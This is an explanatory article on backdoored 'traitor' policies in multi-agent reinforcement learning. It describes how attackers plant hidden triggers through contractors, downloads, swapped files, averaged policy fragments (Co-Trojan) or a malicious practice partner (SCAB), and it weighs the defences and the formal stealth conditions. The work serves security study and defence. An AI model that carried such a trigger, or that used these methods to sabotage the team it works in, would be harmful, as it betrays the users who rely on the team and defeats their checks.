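# Hidden traitor agents: backdoored third-party policies in multi-agent teams

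## What is a hidden traitor agent?

A hidden traitor agent is a software agent or robot that behaves like its cooperating teammates until a signal chosen by an attacker appears, and then acts to make the team fail. "Traitor" refers to the agent's role in the team; the intent to sabotage the team belongs to the attacker who built the agent's decision rule. Most research on the subject comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to act together.

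In Simple Spread, a standard test task, three agents must cover three landmarks without bumping into one another. The agents are discs on a flat surface. Suppose two of the discs run a decision rule that the team's owner trained, and the third runs one that somebody else supplied. In every trial the owner watches, each disc goes to its own landmark and stays there. Weeks later, a particular pattern appears in the third disc's sensor readings. The disc then leaves its landmark and gets in the way of the other two, and the team's score drops.

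An *agent* is whatever takes actions, which in this team is a disc. At each time step it receives an *observation*, such as its own position and the positions of the landmarks and the other discs, and takes an *action*, such as a push to the left. The team then receives a *reward*, a number that is higher when the discs cover the landmarks better and lower when two of them collide. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is its *return*. An agent's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into an action. A *clean policy* is the one the owner means to run, with nothing hidden in it.

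### The standard model of a team

Researchers model such a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is decentralised because each agent chooses its own action, and partially observable because an agent may see only part of the situation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the model by nine elements, written here with slightly different letters as ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

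| Element | Meaning | In the landmark team |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | The three discs |
| S | The possible states of the world, with a probability for each starting state | Where every disc and landmark is, and how fast each disc is moving |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i; one from each agent makes a joint action | Push left, right, up or down, or stay put |
| T | The transition function: how likely each next state is after a given state and joint action | The physics of moving and colliding |
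| R | The reward function: one number for the whole team | Credit for covering landmarks, less a penalty for collisions |
| Ωᵢ | The observations agent i can receive | One disc's readings of itself, the landmarks and its teammates |
| O | The observation function: how likely each set of observations is after a joint action and the state it leads to | How those readings depend on the true positions |
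| H | The horizon: the number of steps in an episode | The length of one trial |
| γ | The discount factor, from 0 to 1: how much a later reward counts against an earlier one | Close to 1 if covering a landmark late is nearly as good as covering it early |

A solution to the model is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy per agent. The local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ after the history hᵢ of its own observations and actions. Each agent acts only on its own history, so the landmark team's joint policy is the product of three factors, π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × π₃(a₃ | h₃). *Substitution*, the replacement of a member's clean policy with a malicious one, changes one factor and leaves the other two unchanged, along with the physics, the sensors and the task.

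Papers on attacks tend to leave out parts of the model. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an attack on cooperative teams that works through a single agent, omits the horizon and the observation function. It also splits the reward function in two, one for the malicious agent and one for its clean teammates, because the attacker trains the malicious agent on a separate reward. The paper writes each policy as if it depended only on the latest observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history, and the networks in BLAST contain a recurrent layer, which carries information forward from one step to the next. This matters for security because only a policy with memory can respond to a signal spread over several observations.

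The model also shows why people would want someone else to train their agents. Suppose a team has three agents, each with two actions, two possible observations and five steps. By Amato's counting formula, each agent has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about 2.1 billion, and the team has 2⁹³ joint policies, about 10²⁸. Realistic problems are larger still, and nobody solves them by search, so owners use learning algorithms to find approximate solutions. This takes simulators, computing power and skill, and Fang and colleagues say users turn to a third party because they lack these.

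### Written rules, learned policies and how teams train

A *rule-based* policy is one a person writes by hand, such as "Go to the nearest landmark unless a teammate is nearer to it." Anyone can read and criticize it. A *learned* policy is usually a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts to raise the return. In the Dec-POMDP, both kinds of policy map histories to actions, so a hidden traitor can replace either.

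The difference between handwritten rules and a neural network matters to both owners and attackers. An owner can check handwritten rules line by line but can't feasibly do the same for a network with many thousands of weights. An attacker who obtains a clean network can retrain it. Handwritten rules have no weights to retrain, and an attacker who can't see the rules has to imitate them by observing the agent's behavior.

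Most cooperative teams learn by centralised training for decentralised execution, in which agents train together but act separately. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and every agent's observations and actions. After training, each agent acts using only its own history. (Amato remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the scheme.) The result is a set of policies that run independently. The owner can replace one policy without changing the others, and unless the owner adds a monitor, nothing in the running team compares one agent's choices with another's.

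Three learning algorithms recur in the attack literature. VDN (value decomposition networks) gives each agent a function that scores its own actions, and trains these functions so that their sum estimates the team's return. QMIX replaces the sum with a mixing network, which can combine the scores in more complicated ways as long as a rise in one agent's score never lowers the team's estimate. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the policies directly, keeping each change small, to favour actions that did better than predicted. The predictions come from a shared estimator, called the "critic", that uses the whole team's information. The deployed agents run without the mixing network or the critic, which are used only in training.

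The test environments are also few:

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, pits a team of learned agents against enemy units in small battles from the video game. The team has three units on the map 3m, eight on 8m and five of two different types on 2s3z.
- Pursuit is a chase. Fang and colleagues use eight pursuers and ten evaders; each pursuer that helps to surround an evader earns a reward of 5, and every time step costs it 0.01.
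- Simple Spread is the landmark task.

All of them are simulations, and Amato counts SMAC as a setting where agents can see nearly everything that matters. A team of real robots with poor sensors and unreliable radio contact would be harder for both the attacker and the owner.

### Backdoors and triggers

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour in a policy that appears only when the policy receives a particular observation or sequence of observations, called the *trigger*. The idea came to reinforcement learning from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of American street signs that identified stop signs as speed limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. The classifier lost less than 1% in accuracy on ordinary images, so a user who tested it only on those would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

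The definition carries over to policies with little change. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defence, describes a backdoored policy as one that behaves like a clean policy on inputs without the trigger and shifts towards behaviour of the attacker's choice on inputs with it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports backdoor attacks outside simulation, on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, using triggers that an attacker can print out.

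*BehaviorGuard* sorts triggers into instant and sequential ones. An instant trigger can be a patch of three by three pixels in the corner of a single image, and a sequential trigger can be a particular run of actions over four consecutive time steps. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yan and Liu, 2024) gives an example from StarCraft that would look to a viewer like a soldier pacing up and down. An enemy unit steps west, east, west and east again while its distance from the backdoored unit alternates between two narrow ranges.

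A backdoor can do more in a team than in a classifier. The sticker produces one wrong label, but a wrong action by one disc changes what the other two discs observe at the next step, and their clean policies then respond to a situation the traitor created. This is how a single compromised member might cause a whole team to fail. Clean teammates may also adapt to the odd behaviour and limit the damage, and Yu and colleagues consider this mutual dependence between agents the main technical obstacle to attacking a team through only one of them.

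### The parties, and where the scenario comes from

The scenario has four roles. The *attacker* builds the malicious policy and gets it into the team. The *user* owns or runs the team and relies on it. The *clean teammates* run the policies the user intended. The fourth role belongs to whoever or whatever produces the trigger after deployment. Published attacks differ in who or what that is, although the papers describing them share a vocabulary.

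The first two roles come from Gu and colleagues, who described a user and a trainer. The user either pays the trainer to train a network or downloads one that is already trained. A user who outsources the training fixes the network's structure in advance, tests the finished network on data the trainer has never seen, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a set level. The trainer can do anything to the training process as long as the finished network passes this test.

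Chen, Qiu and Zhang (2022) applied that arrangement to cooperative teams in *Backdoor Attacks on Multiagent Collaborative Systems*. In their scenario, a user sends the training of a whole team to a cloud platform, and the adversary is a contractor of the platform. After deployment, one adversary agent inside the team performs the trigger actions, and its teammates carry the backdoor. The adversary agent normally cooperates and starts triggering only when it receives a one-bit signal from outside or from a timer. The same three researchers returned to triggering through an agent's actions in a journal article, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (2026).

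In 2024, Yu and colleagues reversed this arrangement by putting the backdoor into a single agent and leaving its teammates clean. The attacker triggers it from outside the team by steering an ordinary object in the agent's view, such as the pacing enemy soldier. They also describe two ways an attacker could plant the backdoor. In the first, the attacker participates in a system that several parties run jointly. She takes a clean trained model, retrains it to include the backdoor and deploys it in the team as a hidden "traitor". In the second, a user outsources the training, and the attacker plants the backdoor as the platform's contractor. In both cases, she can alter some of the observations and rewards in the training data but cannot change the network's structure.

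Fang and colleagues repeat both scenarios almost word for word in BLAST, which extends the 2024 paper and appeared in a peer-reviewed IEEE journal in 2026. BLAST is the fuller study, but the traitor wording predates it. Both papers present the scenarios as possibilities, not as events that have happened.

A contractor who trains the whole team could backdoor every agent in it, but chooses one because, as Yu and colleagues argue, poisoning all of them takes more resources and is easier to notice. A participant legitimately controls only one agent. The others have already agreed to work with it, and there may be no single owner with the authority to inspect what it runs.

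*IMPOSTER* (Chang, 2025), a student project that borrows much of its framing from BLAST, loosens the assumptions. The policy that the attacker replaces "could be rule-based rather than learned", and the attacker may have only *black-box access* to the clean policy. With black-box access, the attacker can submit an observation and see the action the policy returns, but doesn't know its logic, weights, reward function or training method. Chang still gives the attacker full access to the rules by which the environment changes, in effect a working copy of the simulator, which is a generous assumption outside public benchmarks. The rule-based case is untested, because Chang attacked only a learned policy, a QMIX team on Simple Spread.

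Chang allows the trigger to be either a signal the attacker controls or a state of the environment that arises on its own. In the second case, the attacker does not need to be near the team when it fails, but gives up control over when that happens.

### Faulty agents, always-on traitors and hostile opponents

An agent can ruin a team's work without being a hidden traitor. The most ordinary case is a *faulty agent*, with a broken sensor, a bug, or a policy that training never prepared for the situation. Gu and colleagues make a similar distinction between backdoors and adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a classifier to go wrong. Adversarial examples exploit bugs in honestly trained models, whereas an attacker puts a backdoor in deliberately. Ordinary testing tends to reveal faults at some rate, but it will hardly ever reveal a backdoor with a rare trigger.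 Faults also aren't optimized to do harm. A disc that stops dead leaves one landmark uncovered, while a traitor's training has rewarded it for whatever hurts the team most, which may well include keeping the other two discs off their landmarks.

An *always-on traitor* works against its own side from the first step, with no trigger and no disguise. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) study such agents in *CuDA2* and compare them to a footballer who plays badly on purpose. They first train a clean team on StarCraft maps with six or eight units a side. They then add one or more traitors and train them on the negative of the team's reward, plus a bonus for pushing the clean agents into unfamiliar states. The traitors cannot shoot their teammates, but they can collide with them and spoil their formation. Such an agent never has to pass for clean, so it is much easier to build than a hidden one, but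 a user who checks the team's win rate over a few trial games should notice the problem.

A *hostile opponent* is on the other side, and everyone expects it to do harm. It matters here because its actions can trigger a traitor's backdoor. *BackdooRL* (Wang et al., 2021) showed in two-player competitive games that an opponent could trigger a backdoor in its victim through its own actions, without tampering with the victim's observations directly. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), another paper on defence, separates such attacks from those that alter the observation itself, for example with a patch on the image. In BLAST's StarCraft experiments, the attacker controls an enemy unit for the four or five steps that the trigger lasts, then returns it to the game's built-in controller. A user reviewing the match could easily miss the unit's slightly odd behaviour, because enemies move about constantly in the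 game.

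## How does a third-party policy get into the team?

A third party can bring its own agent to a jointly run team, train an agent under contract, publish one for download, or replace one that the user keeps in storage. When agents learn by pooling their policies, an attacker can contribute poisoned parts. An attacker can also supply a practice partner that teaches the user's own agent a backdoor during training but never joins the team. These routes give an attacker very different amounts of access, and only some leave the user with a clean policy to compare with the suspect one.

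### Supplying, training, publishing or swapping a policy

A participant can most easily get a backdoored policy into the team, because the team expects her to bring an agent. If she retrains a clean model, as Yu et al. and Fang et al. assume, other parties who still hold that model may be able to detect the change by feeding both agents the same observations and comparing their actions. If she brings an agent of her own design, they have no clean model to compare it with.

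A contractor who runs the training can see and alter every observation, reward and weight. According to *BehaviorGuard*, the 2023 attack *One4All* changes only one agent's observations or rewards. *BackdooRL* builds the victim's entire policy. It hard-codes a victim that can read a yes-or-no flag from the opponent, records that victim's games against an opponent that sometimes plays the trigger, and trains one network to copy the recorded moves. The recordings leave out the flag, so the network has to learn to recognize the trigger from what it observes, and the user receives a single network with nothing visible that switches its behavior.

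The contracting firm may be honest. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), the attacker could be a malicious employee who tampers with the training environment and the reward function. The user has the finished network, including its weights, and the original environment, but has no clean policy and lacks the resources to train a new one. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), the attacker supplies the simulator, so a contractor who trained a policy in it could deliver a backdoor without knowing it.

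When a user downloads a backdoored policy, the attacker has already finished her work and can't adjust anything afterwards. She knows the user's team only through public information, such as a common benchmark or a popular type of robot. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have downloaded over 2.6 billion pre-trained models from the public repository Hugging Face. It doesn't give a separate count for policies for cooperating agents, which are presumably a very small share.

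In swapping, the user starts with a clean policy, and an attacker overwrites the stored file or slips a different one into an update. Chang has this route in mind for an attacker with black-box access. An update suits the attacker because the user expects the file to change and won't be surprised if the agent acts a little differently. A user who kept the old version can still compare the two by running them side by side.

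### A backdoor assembled from shared parts

Some systems train agents separately and let them pool what they learn. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, attack a system that works in rounds. In each round, every agent trains in its own copy of the environment. The agents then share their policies and average them:

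π(a | s) = (1/N) × [π₁(a | s) + … + π_N(a | s)]

The average of the submitted policies becomes everyone's starting point for the next round. An attacker who submits a fully backdoored policy risks someone noticing that it is odd. The paper's method, *Co-Trojan*, divides the backdoor among several attackers, each of whom submits a policy containing only a fragment. The backdoor ends up in the benign agents, even though their owners never installed anyone else's agent.

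The paper illustrates the idea with a maze. A single attacker trains in a doctored maze, where an obstacle blocks the shortest path whenever the agent comes near, and so submits a policy that takes a longer route. With two attackers, one trains with only the left half of the obstacle and the other with only the right half. Neither half blocks the path, so both submit policies that look almost normal. According to Gao and colleagues, a benign agent that learns from both then avoids the shortest path, although its own maze has no obstacle. They don't explain why averaging two policies that both use the path should produce one that avoids it.

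The general method looks for places to hide the trigger. It takes the states that a well-trained agent normally visits, computes their covariance matrix, and finds the directions in which they vary most. Gao and colleagues call the space that these directions span the "safe subspace". Triggers go in the remaining directions, which normal play hardly uses. The attackers divide the remaining directions among themselves so that attacker i gets a trigger fragment fᵢ confined to her share, and the full trigger f is the average of the fragments. The theorem says that the averaged policy stays close to the intended backdoored one:

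‖π(s + f) − (1/N) × [π(s + f₁) + … + π(s + f_N)]‖ ≤ 2LB

L limits how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change when its input changes, and B limits the expected size of a state containing the trigger. This is a weak guarantee. The bound doesn't shrink with more training or more attackers. In the paper's policy norm, two sets of action probabilities can differ by at most 2, so the inequality rules nothing out once L × B reaches 1. The proof also applies a limit on an average to each individual trigger, which doesn't follow.

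The experiments use two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. Agents with the assembled backdoor scored much lower when the trigger appeared than when it didn't, and about as low as agents attacked with *TrojDRL*, an older method that plants the whole backdoor at once. Gao and colleagues report these results as curves, without a table of figures. They ran no detector on the fragments, so only argument supports the claim that a fragment is harder to spot. Both games are single-player, and the agents shared what they had learned but never acted together. It is an open question whether a backdoor assembled this way would make a cooperating team fail.

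### What each route gives the attacker

The table includes the practice-partner route, which the next part explains. "Change" refers to what the attacker can alter directly.

| Route | Attacker can read | Attacker can change | Clean policy to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A participant supplies its own agent | Its own agent in full, and often a clean model of the team | Its own agent in full | Yes, if others kept the clean model she started from |
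| A contractor trains the policy | Observations, rewards and weights during training | The same, until delivery | No, though the user may have the original environment |
| The user downloads a policy | The published policy, and public facts about the task | The policy, until the user downloads it | Usually no |
| Somebody swaps a stored policy or an update | At least the clean policy's answers to queries, and the environment's rules | The file that the team will run | Yes, if the user kept a copy out of the attacker's reach |
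| Agents share policies | The policies that others share | The policies that the attackers submit | Only if the user saved its agent before the sharing began |
| A supplied partner trains with the user's agent | What the partner observes as a player, and its own reward | The partner's moves | No, unless the user trains another agent without the partner |

Contractors have the most access, and the user has the least to check their work against. The attacker in the last row has by far the least access. She never touches the user's agent, its rewards or its observations, and the user does all the training.

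### A practice partner that teaches a backdoor

Developers often download a ready-made agent for their own agent to practise with. SCAB (for "supply-chain backdoor"), an attack that Liu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, exploits this habit. The downloaded partner sees what any player in its position would see and makes only legal moves. By the end of training, the developer's agent, which the paper calls the victim, has learned to respond to one sequence of moves with another that hurts its own play. In most of the experiments, both sequences consisted of doing nothing for four steps.

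The attacker prepares three components in advance. The first is an ordinary policy that plays to win, the winner of a tournament among ten policies. The second is a policy that loses as fast as it can against any opponent. In Pong it dodges the ball, in Boxing it stops punching and moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround it drives into the nearest wall. The third is a detector, a small network that works out the victim's last move from changes in what the partner sees. It was right more than 99.5% of the time in every game.

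During training, the partner switches between four states:

1. *Winning.* The partner plays the ordinary policy. At random moments, at a rate called the trigger injection probability, it moves to the next state.
2. *Triggering.* It performs the trigger, which usually means standing still for four steps.
3. *Observing.* It plays normally again while the detector reads the victim's next four moves. If any of them departs from the backdoor sequence, the partner returns to Winning and the victim gains nothing.
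4. *Rewarding.* If all four moves match, the partner plays to lose until it has given away a set amount of reward. Then it returns to Winning.

The victim then learns the backdoor through its own reinforcement learning, which raises the estimated value of an action when good rewards tend to follow it. In Pong, if the victim freezes after the partner has frozen, the partner soon starts missing the ball, so the victim's estimate for freezing in that situation goes up. The estimate is correct for the training data, since freezing does lead to good rewards against this partner. After deployment, a different opponent who knows the trigger can make the victim freeze without giving it any reward in return. Liu and colleagues also trained a small extra network that such an opponent can use to time the trigger for the most damage.

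The main experiments tested two learning algorithms on three games: PPO, the single-agent parent of MAPPO, and DQN, which learns a value for each action. Each combination was run with two kinds of network. Both received the last ten frames of the game, but only the LSTM, a recurrent network, also had a memory of earlier frames. The results below are for a trigger injection probability of 3%. Trigger success rate is the share of randomly timed triggers that made the victim perform the whole backdoor sequence. The arrows show how the victim's average return changed as trigger moves rose from 0% to 30% of time steps.

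| Game and algorithm | CNN: trigger success | CNN: return | LSTM: trigger success | LSTM: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, PPO | 34.4% | 15.3 → 9.4 | 48.0% | 14.1 → 3.7 |
| Pong, DQN | 31.4% | 13.0 → 8.6 | 39.0% | 14.0 → 5.5 |
| Boxing, PPO | 35.0% | 87.6 → 57.1 | 91.3% | 82.6 → 13.1 |
| Boxing, DQN | 33.8% | 78.3 → 56.2 | 86.5% | 80.5 → 27.4 |
| Surround, PPO | 67.3% | 8.9 → 5.0 | 83.2% | 9.0 → 0.7 |
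| Surround, DQN | 53.4% | 9.2 → 5.8 | 84.4% | 9.3 → 1.3 |

The conference summary of *Fox in the Henhouse* reports that the attacker can activate the backdoor over 90% of the time and cut the victim's performance by 80%. Only one of the twelve combinations, Boxing with PPO and an LSTM, passes 90%, and there the victim's return fell by 84%. Victims with a CNN lost between 28% and 44%, and in Pong most triggers failed whatever the network. A victim with memory learns the backdoor more easily, because the reward for freezing arrives some time after the trigger. This is a concern for cooperative teams, whose agents often have recurrent networks.

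Filling 30% of play with triggers is also a lot. At 10%, the return in the best case fell much less, from 82.6 to 67.9. An attacker who wants to stay hidden would presumably use triggers in far less than 10% of play, and would need each one to have a significant effect.

Some of the paper's other figures should be read with caution. Its summary equates the 3% setting with 3% corruption of the training data, but in the published pseudocode the partner makes its random draw at every step in the Winning state, which would start a trigger about once every 33 such steps. Four-step triggers could then fill up to a tenth of play, not counting the deliberate losing. Two tables also report different success rates, 67.3% and 39.7%, for what looks like the same experiment, with the same game, algorithm, network, trigger and response. The victim's normal play was also sometimes worse after training with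 the malicious partner. In Pong with PPO and a CNN, a victim trained with an honest partner averaged 18.9, while one trained with the attacker's partner averaged 15.3 even without triggers. A user who had trained only with the malicious partner would not have the honest-partner score for comparison.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues test the attack within a team by putting the partner and the victim on the same side in Volleyball Pong, a game with two players a side. Losing on purpose would now hurt the victim's score too, so the partner instead punishes the victim with bad play when it *doesn't* give the backdoor response, and goes back to playing well when it does. At the 3% setting, 41.7% of triggers worked, and the victim's return fell from 10.0 to 3.3 when triggers filled 30% of play. A little of this drop comes from having a teammate who keeps standing still, since a victim with no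 backdoor also fell from 12.1 to 10.4 under the same triggers. The rest is a large effect for an attack with so little access. Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary and concede that a teammate who plays badly is easier to notice than an opponent who does, though they reply that no agent cooperates perfectly all the time.

Further training against normal players removes the backdoor only slowly. When Liu and colleagues trained the Surround victim (PPO with an LSTM) this way, the trigger success rate fell from 83.2% to 78.5% after 64,000 extra steps and to 69.5% after 128,000. By then, with triggers present for 30% of play, the victim's return had recovered from 0.7 to 3.1, compared with 9.4 without triggers. Training against a variety of opponents from the start didn't prevent the attack.

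A practical weakness of SCAB is that the attacker must distribute a program. The partner has to keep a running total of its reward and switch between policies, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary neural network can't quite do this. A user who accepts only weights and runs them in their own code would block the current attack. Liu and colleagues suggest that a later version might build the switching into the network itself.

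### Why an attacker with deep access might still want a backdoor

Liu and colleagues present SCAB as an answer to a flaw in earlier attacks, most of which assume that the attacker can read and rewrite the victim's observations, rewards or weights. The researchers say that such access "would obviate the need to attack," because someone who already controls the victim's training has no reason to hide a trigger in it.

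The objection leaves out timing. A contractor has complete control of the policy during training but none after delivery. A policy that fails straight away won't pass the user's acceptance test, so it never joins the team. A backdoor lets her use the access she has now to cause a failure later, when she chooses and when the team may be doing something important. The same goes for a malicious employee, who may have left the company by then. The contractor also doesn't have to break into anything, because the user has hired her to do the training. Liu and colleagues recognize that *BackdooRL* assumes a user who outsources the entire job, but they still consider this much access unrealistic. It would be for an outsider, but contractors ordinarily have it.

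Deniability is another reason for an attacker to use a backdoor, since open sabotage points to whoever had access at the time. If one agent out of several behaves strangely for a few seconds, months after delivery, the obvious explanation is a fault, because learned policies do odd things anyway. The person who shows the agent the trigger need not be the person who trained it, which makes it harder to prove a link between the failure and the attacker. But each use of the trigger leaves another instance in the logs, and an investigator who finds the same few observations before every failure will stop treating the failures as coincidence. Nobody seems to have tested how many uses it takes for that to happen.

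The objection holds for some attackers. A participant who still operates her own agent during the mission can send it an order to misbehave, or load a different policy just before the mission starts. She needs a trained-in backdoor only if the other parties inspect the policy and lock it beforehand, or if her agent will be out of contact. An intruder who can overwrite policy files on the user's machines could probably steal or delete data with much less effort. A backdoor makes sense for the intruder only if she wants the team to fail later and without anyone looking for an intruder.

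### Malicious code and malicious policies

Attackers plant malicious models in public repositories. In almost all documented cases, the file contains code that attacks the computer that opens it, whether or not the model works, to steal passwords or take control of the machine. A malicious policy, however, can consist only of weights or ordinary rules. Such a policy does its damage through the agent's actions in the team. It doesn't harm the computer, and a malware scanner won't detect it.

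*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, published by the security firm HiddenLayer on 7 May 2026, describes a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool. The fake copied the real tool's description almost word for word. It was among the most popular items on Hugging Face and had over 200,000 downloads when the platform removed it. Its loader script fetched a program that steals information from Windows computers, which was written in Rust according to The Hacker News (2026). A user had to run the script, so the download count doesn't measure how many machines were infected.

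Loading a model file can be enough to run malicious code, because many models come in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain instructions that Python carries out as it loads the file. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) examines two weight files that ran shell commands on loading, looked through sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download from it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* reports that the security firm ReversingLabs found at least two models that used pickling to evade detection. The method, according to The Next Web (2026), is to put the malicious code at the very start of the file and compress it in an unusual format that breaks the platform's scanner. The same article reports that another firm, JFrog, found more than 100 models that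 could run arbitrary code.

Government agencies treat malicious code in model files and backdoors in the models themselves as separate dangers. The fullest official account is NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance endorsed by cyber-security agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and four other countries. Its entry on malicious code includes a case study based on research from 2025, but its entry on model poisoning, which covers backdoors, has no case study. The guidance says that adversaries already poison AI training data and that several organizations have been victims, but it doesn't name them or say whether any of the poisoning created a backdoor trigger. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 audit that found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models, but that figure doesn't show how many policies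 contain a backdoor.

Nobody appears to have documented a backdoored policy in a deployed team of agents, and such policies are known only from research. The known cases do show that strangers can get malicious files onto many people's machines through a public repository, and a backdoored policy could be downloaded the same way.

The lack of known cases is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attack. Security firms constantly scan for recognizable malware behavior, such as contacting a server, but they have no comparable way to scan policies. The victim of a good backdoor would probably record the failure as an ordinary fault. However, criminals also have less reason to backdoor policies than to spread malware. Passwords stolen from any computer are worth money, while a backdoored policy is useful only if the attacker gains from one particular team's failure and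 can show that team the trigger. Until cooperating agents do more valuable work, it is at least as likely that attacks are rare as that they go undetected.

### What signatures, hashes and records establish

A *hash* is a short string computed from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a user who recorded the hash of a clean policy can check later that the team is still running the same file. A *digital signature* also ties the file to a key holder. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since.

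Both checks work well against a swap, unless the attacker can replace the recorded hash or get the signing key. Of the two, only a check for OpenAI's own signature could have exposed the fake OpenAI repository, because a hash published on the fake page would have matched the fake file.

Neither check shows that a policy is benign. NCSC New Zealand notes that verifying data confirms that a file matches its source but misses any changes made before publication. Likewise, a contractor who plants a backdoor in a policy and then signs the file produces a valid signature on a malicious policy, as does a participant who signs her own malicious agent. In a system attacked with Co-Trojan, every poisoned fragment could arrive with a correct signature from the agent that sent it. After a SCAB attack, the user can honestly hash and sign their own agent, because they trained it themselves and nobody has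 changed it since.

Safer file formats have a similar limit. NCSC New Zealand recommends formats that store only weights and can't run code, and says they rarely have significant drawbacks. These formats would stop the pickle attacks but not a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is part of what they store.

Records of how a policy was made can do more. NCSC New Zealand advises organizations to keep an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components, and describes methods under development that track every change to a dataset since its creation. For a policy, a useful record would list who trained it, from which starting model, in which simulator and with which partners. A malicious contractor can falsify the parts she writes herself, so the record is only as reliable as the people who keep it. It still increases her risk, because it links her name to the policy long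 after delivery. It's also almost the only defence of this type that is relevant to SCAB. If a user finds a backdoor in one agent, the list of training partners shows which other agents trained with the same partner.

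## What must the attacker achieve, and how is it measured?

The attacker needs a policy that behaves like the clean one when the trigger is absent and makes the team fail when the trigger appears. Papers on attacks share these two conditions but differ in how closely the traitor must match the clean policy and in what counts as failure, so a traitor that is considered well hidden in one paper might not be in another.

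### The two conditions

Call the traitor agent k. Its clean policy is πₖ, the malicious policy that replaces it is μₖ, and its teammates' clean policies together are π₋ₖ. The conditions are then:

1. *Without the trigger:* D(μₖ(· | h), πₖ(· | h)) ≤ ε for every history h that doesn't contain the trigger.
2. *With the trigger:* J(μₖ, π₋ₖ) ≤ J(πₖ, π₋ₖ) − Δ, where both teams play episodes that contain the trigger.

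D is the distance between two sets of action probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). It runs from 0, when the probabilities are the same, to 1, when the policies have no action in common. J is the team's average return. The attacker wants ε close to 0 and Δ as large as possible.

*BehaviorGuard* defines the second condition by the agent's actions instead of the team's return. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* narrows the attacker's target to a single action. If the agent chooses from a list, the attacker's error is the probability that the agent picks any action other than the target. If actions are continuous, such as the force on a motor, the error is the expected distance from the target action. An attack can succeed by these definitions without making the team fail. A disc might leave its landmark on cue and a teammate might take its place, which is why the second condition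 above uses the team's return.

The two conditions don't conflict if the trigger never occurs in normal operation, and *Beware Untrusted Simulators* requires this of its triggers. BLAST's triggers don't meet this requirement because they consist of moves an enemy unit could make in any game. The trigger might therefore occur by accident in an ordinary game, and the traitor would reveal itself at a time the attacker hadn't chosen. A good trigger of this kind has to look natural but almost never occur by chance.

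*Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers* (Wei, Han and colleagues, 2025) turns the conditions into a single optimisation problem for one agent. The attacker maximises her own return when the trigger is active, while keeping the policy's return without the trigger above (1 − η) times the best achievable return, where η is small. The trigger is a slight disturbance of the environment, such as a motor running a little out of step. At any step, the disturbance may change the probability of each possible next state by at most a small amount, so that a user with limited data can't tell the disturbed environment from the normal one.

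### Three meanings of "identical"

Chang requires a traitor to "behave identically to clean agents" until the trigger appears. The strictest reading is that the traitor takes the same action as the clean policy after every history without the trigger. This test suits policies that don't choose at random, such as agents trained with VDN or QMIX, which normally take their highest-scoring action once deployed. A user with a copy of the clean policy can show that the two differ by finding a single mismatch.

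Some policies choose actions at random, as MAPPO agents can. Such an agent may go left in one trial and right in the next from the same history, so a mismatch between single actions doesn't show that two policies differ. The natural requirement is for the traitor to give every action the same probability as the clean policy does, which is the first condition with ε = 0. This is still very strict. The probability of a whole trial is a product of factors for the physics and for each agent's choices, so if the traitor's factors match the clean policy's, every trial is as likely as before. The average return and everything else a user could measure from outside therefore stay the same.

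When the probabilities match only approximately, small differences add up over an episode. If the traitor is within distance ε of the clean policy at each step, it changes the course of at most a fraction H × ε of episodes, where H is the number of steps per episode. With 30 steps and ε = 0.001, that is at most 3% of episodes.

The loosest reading requires only that the team earn the same return on average. Suppose the clean disc reaches its landmark by moving right and then up, while the traitor moves up and then right. They arrive at the same time and earn about the same score, although almost all their actions differ. The traitor's team can also have the same average return but a wider spread between good and bad episodes.

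A group of related papers defines stealth by a slightly stricter version of equal returns. *SleeperNets* (2024) notes that an attacker can define stealth in several ways, and chooses to require that the poisoned agent do as well as an honestly trained one in the original task. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this as a formula,

(1/|S|) × Σ |V(s; poisoned) − V(s; clean)|,

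where V(s) is the return a policy can expect when it starts from state s, and the sum runs over all states. The attacker tries to make this as small as possible. Because the formula compares the policies state by state, a gain in one state can't cancel a loss in another, as it can in an overall average. But two policies can still take different actions everywhere and score zero.

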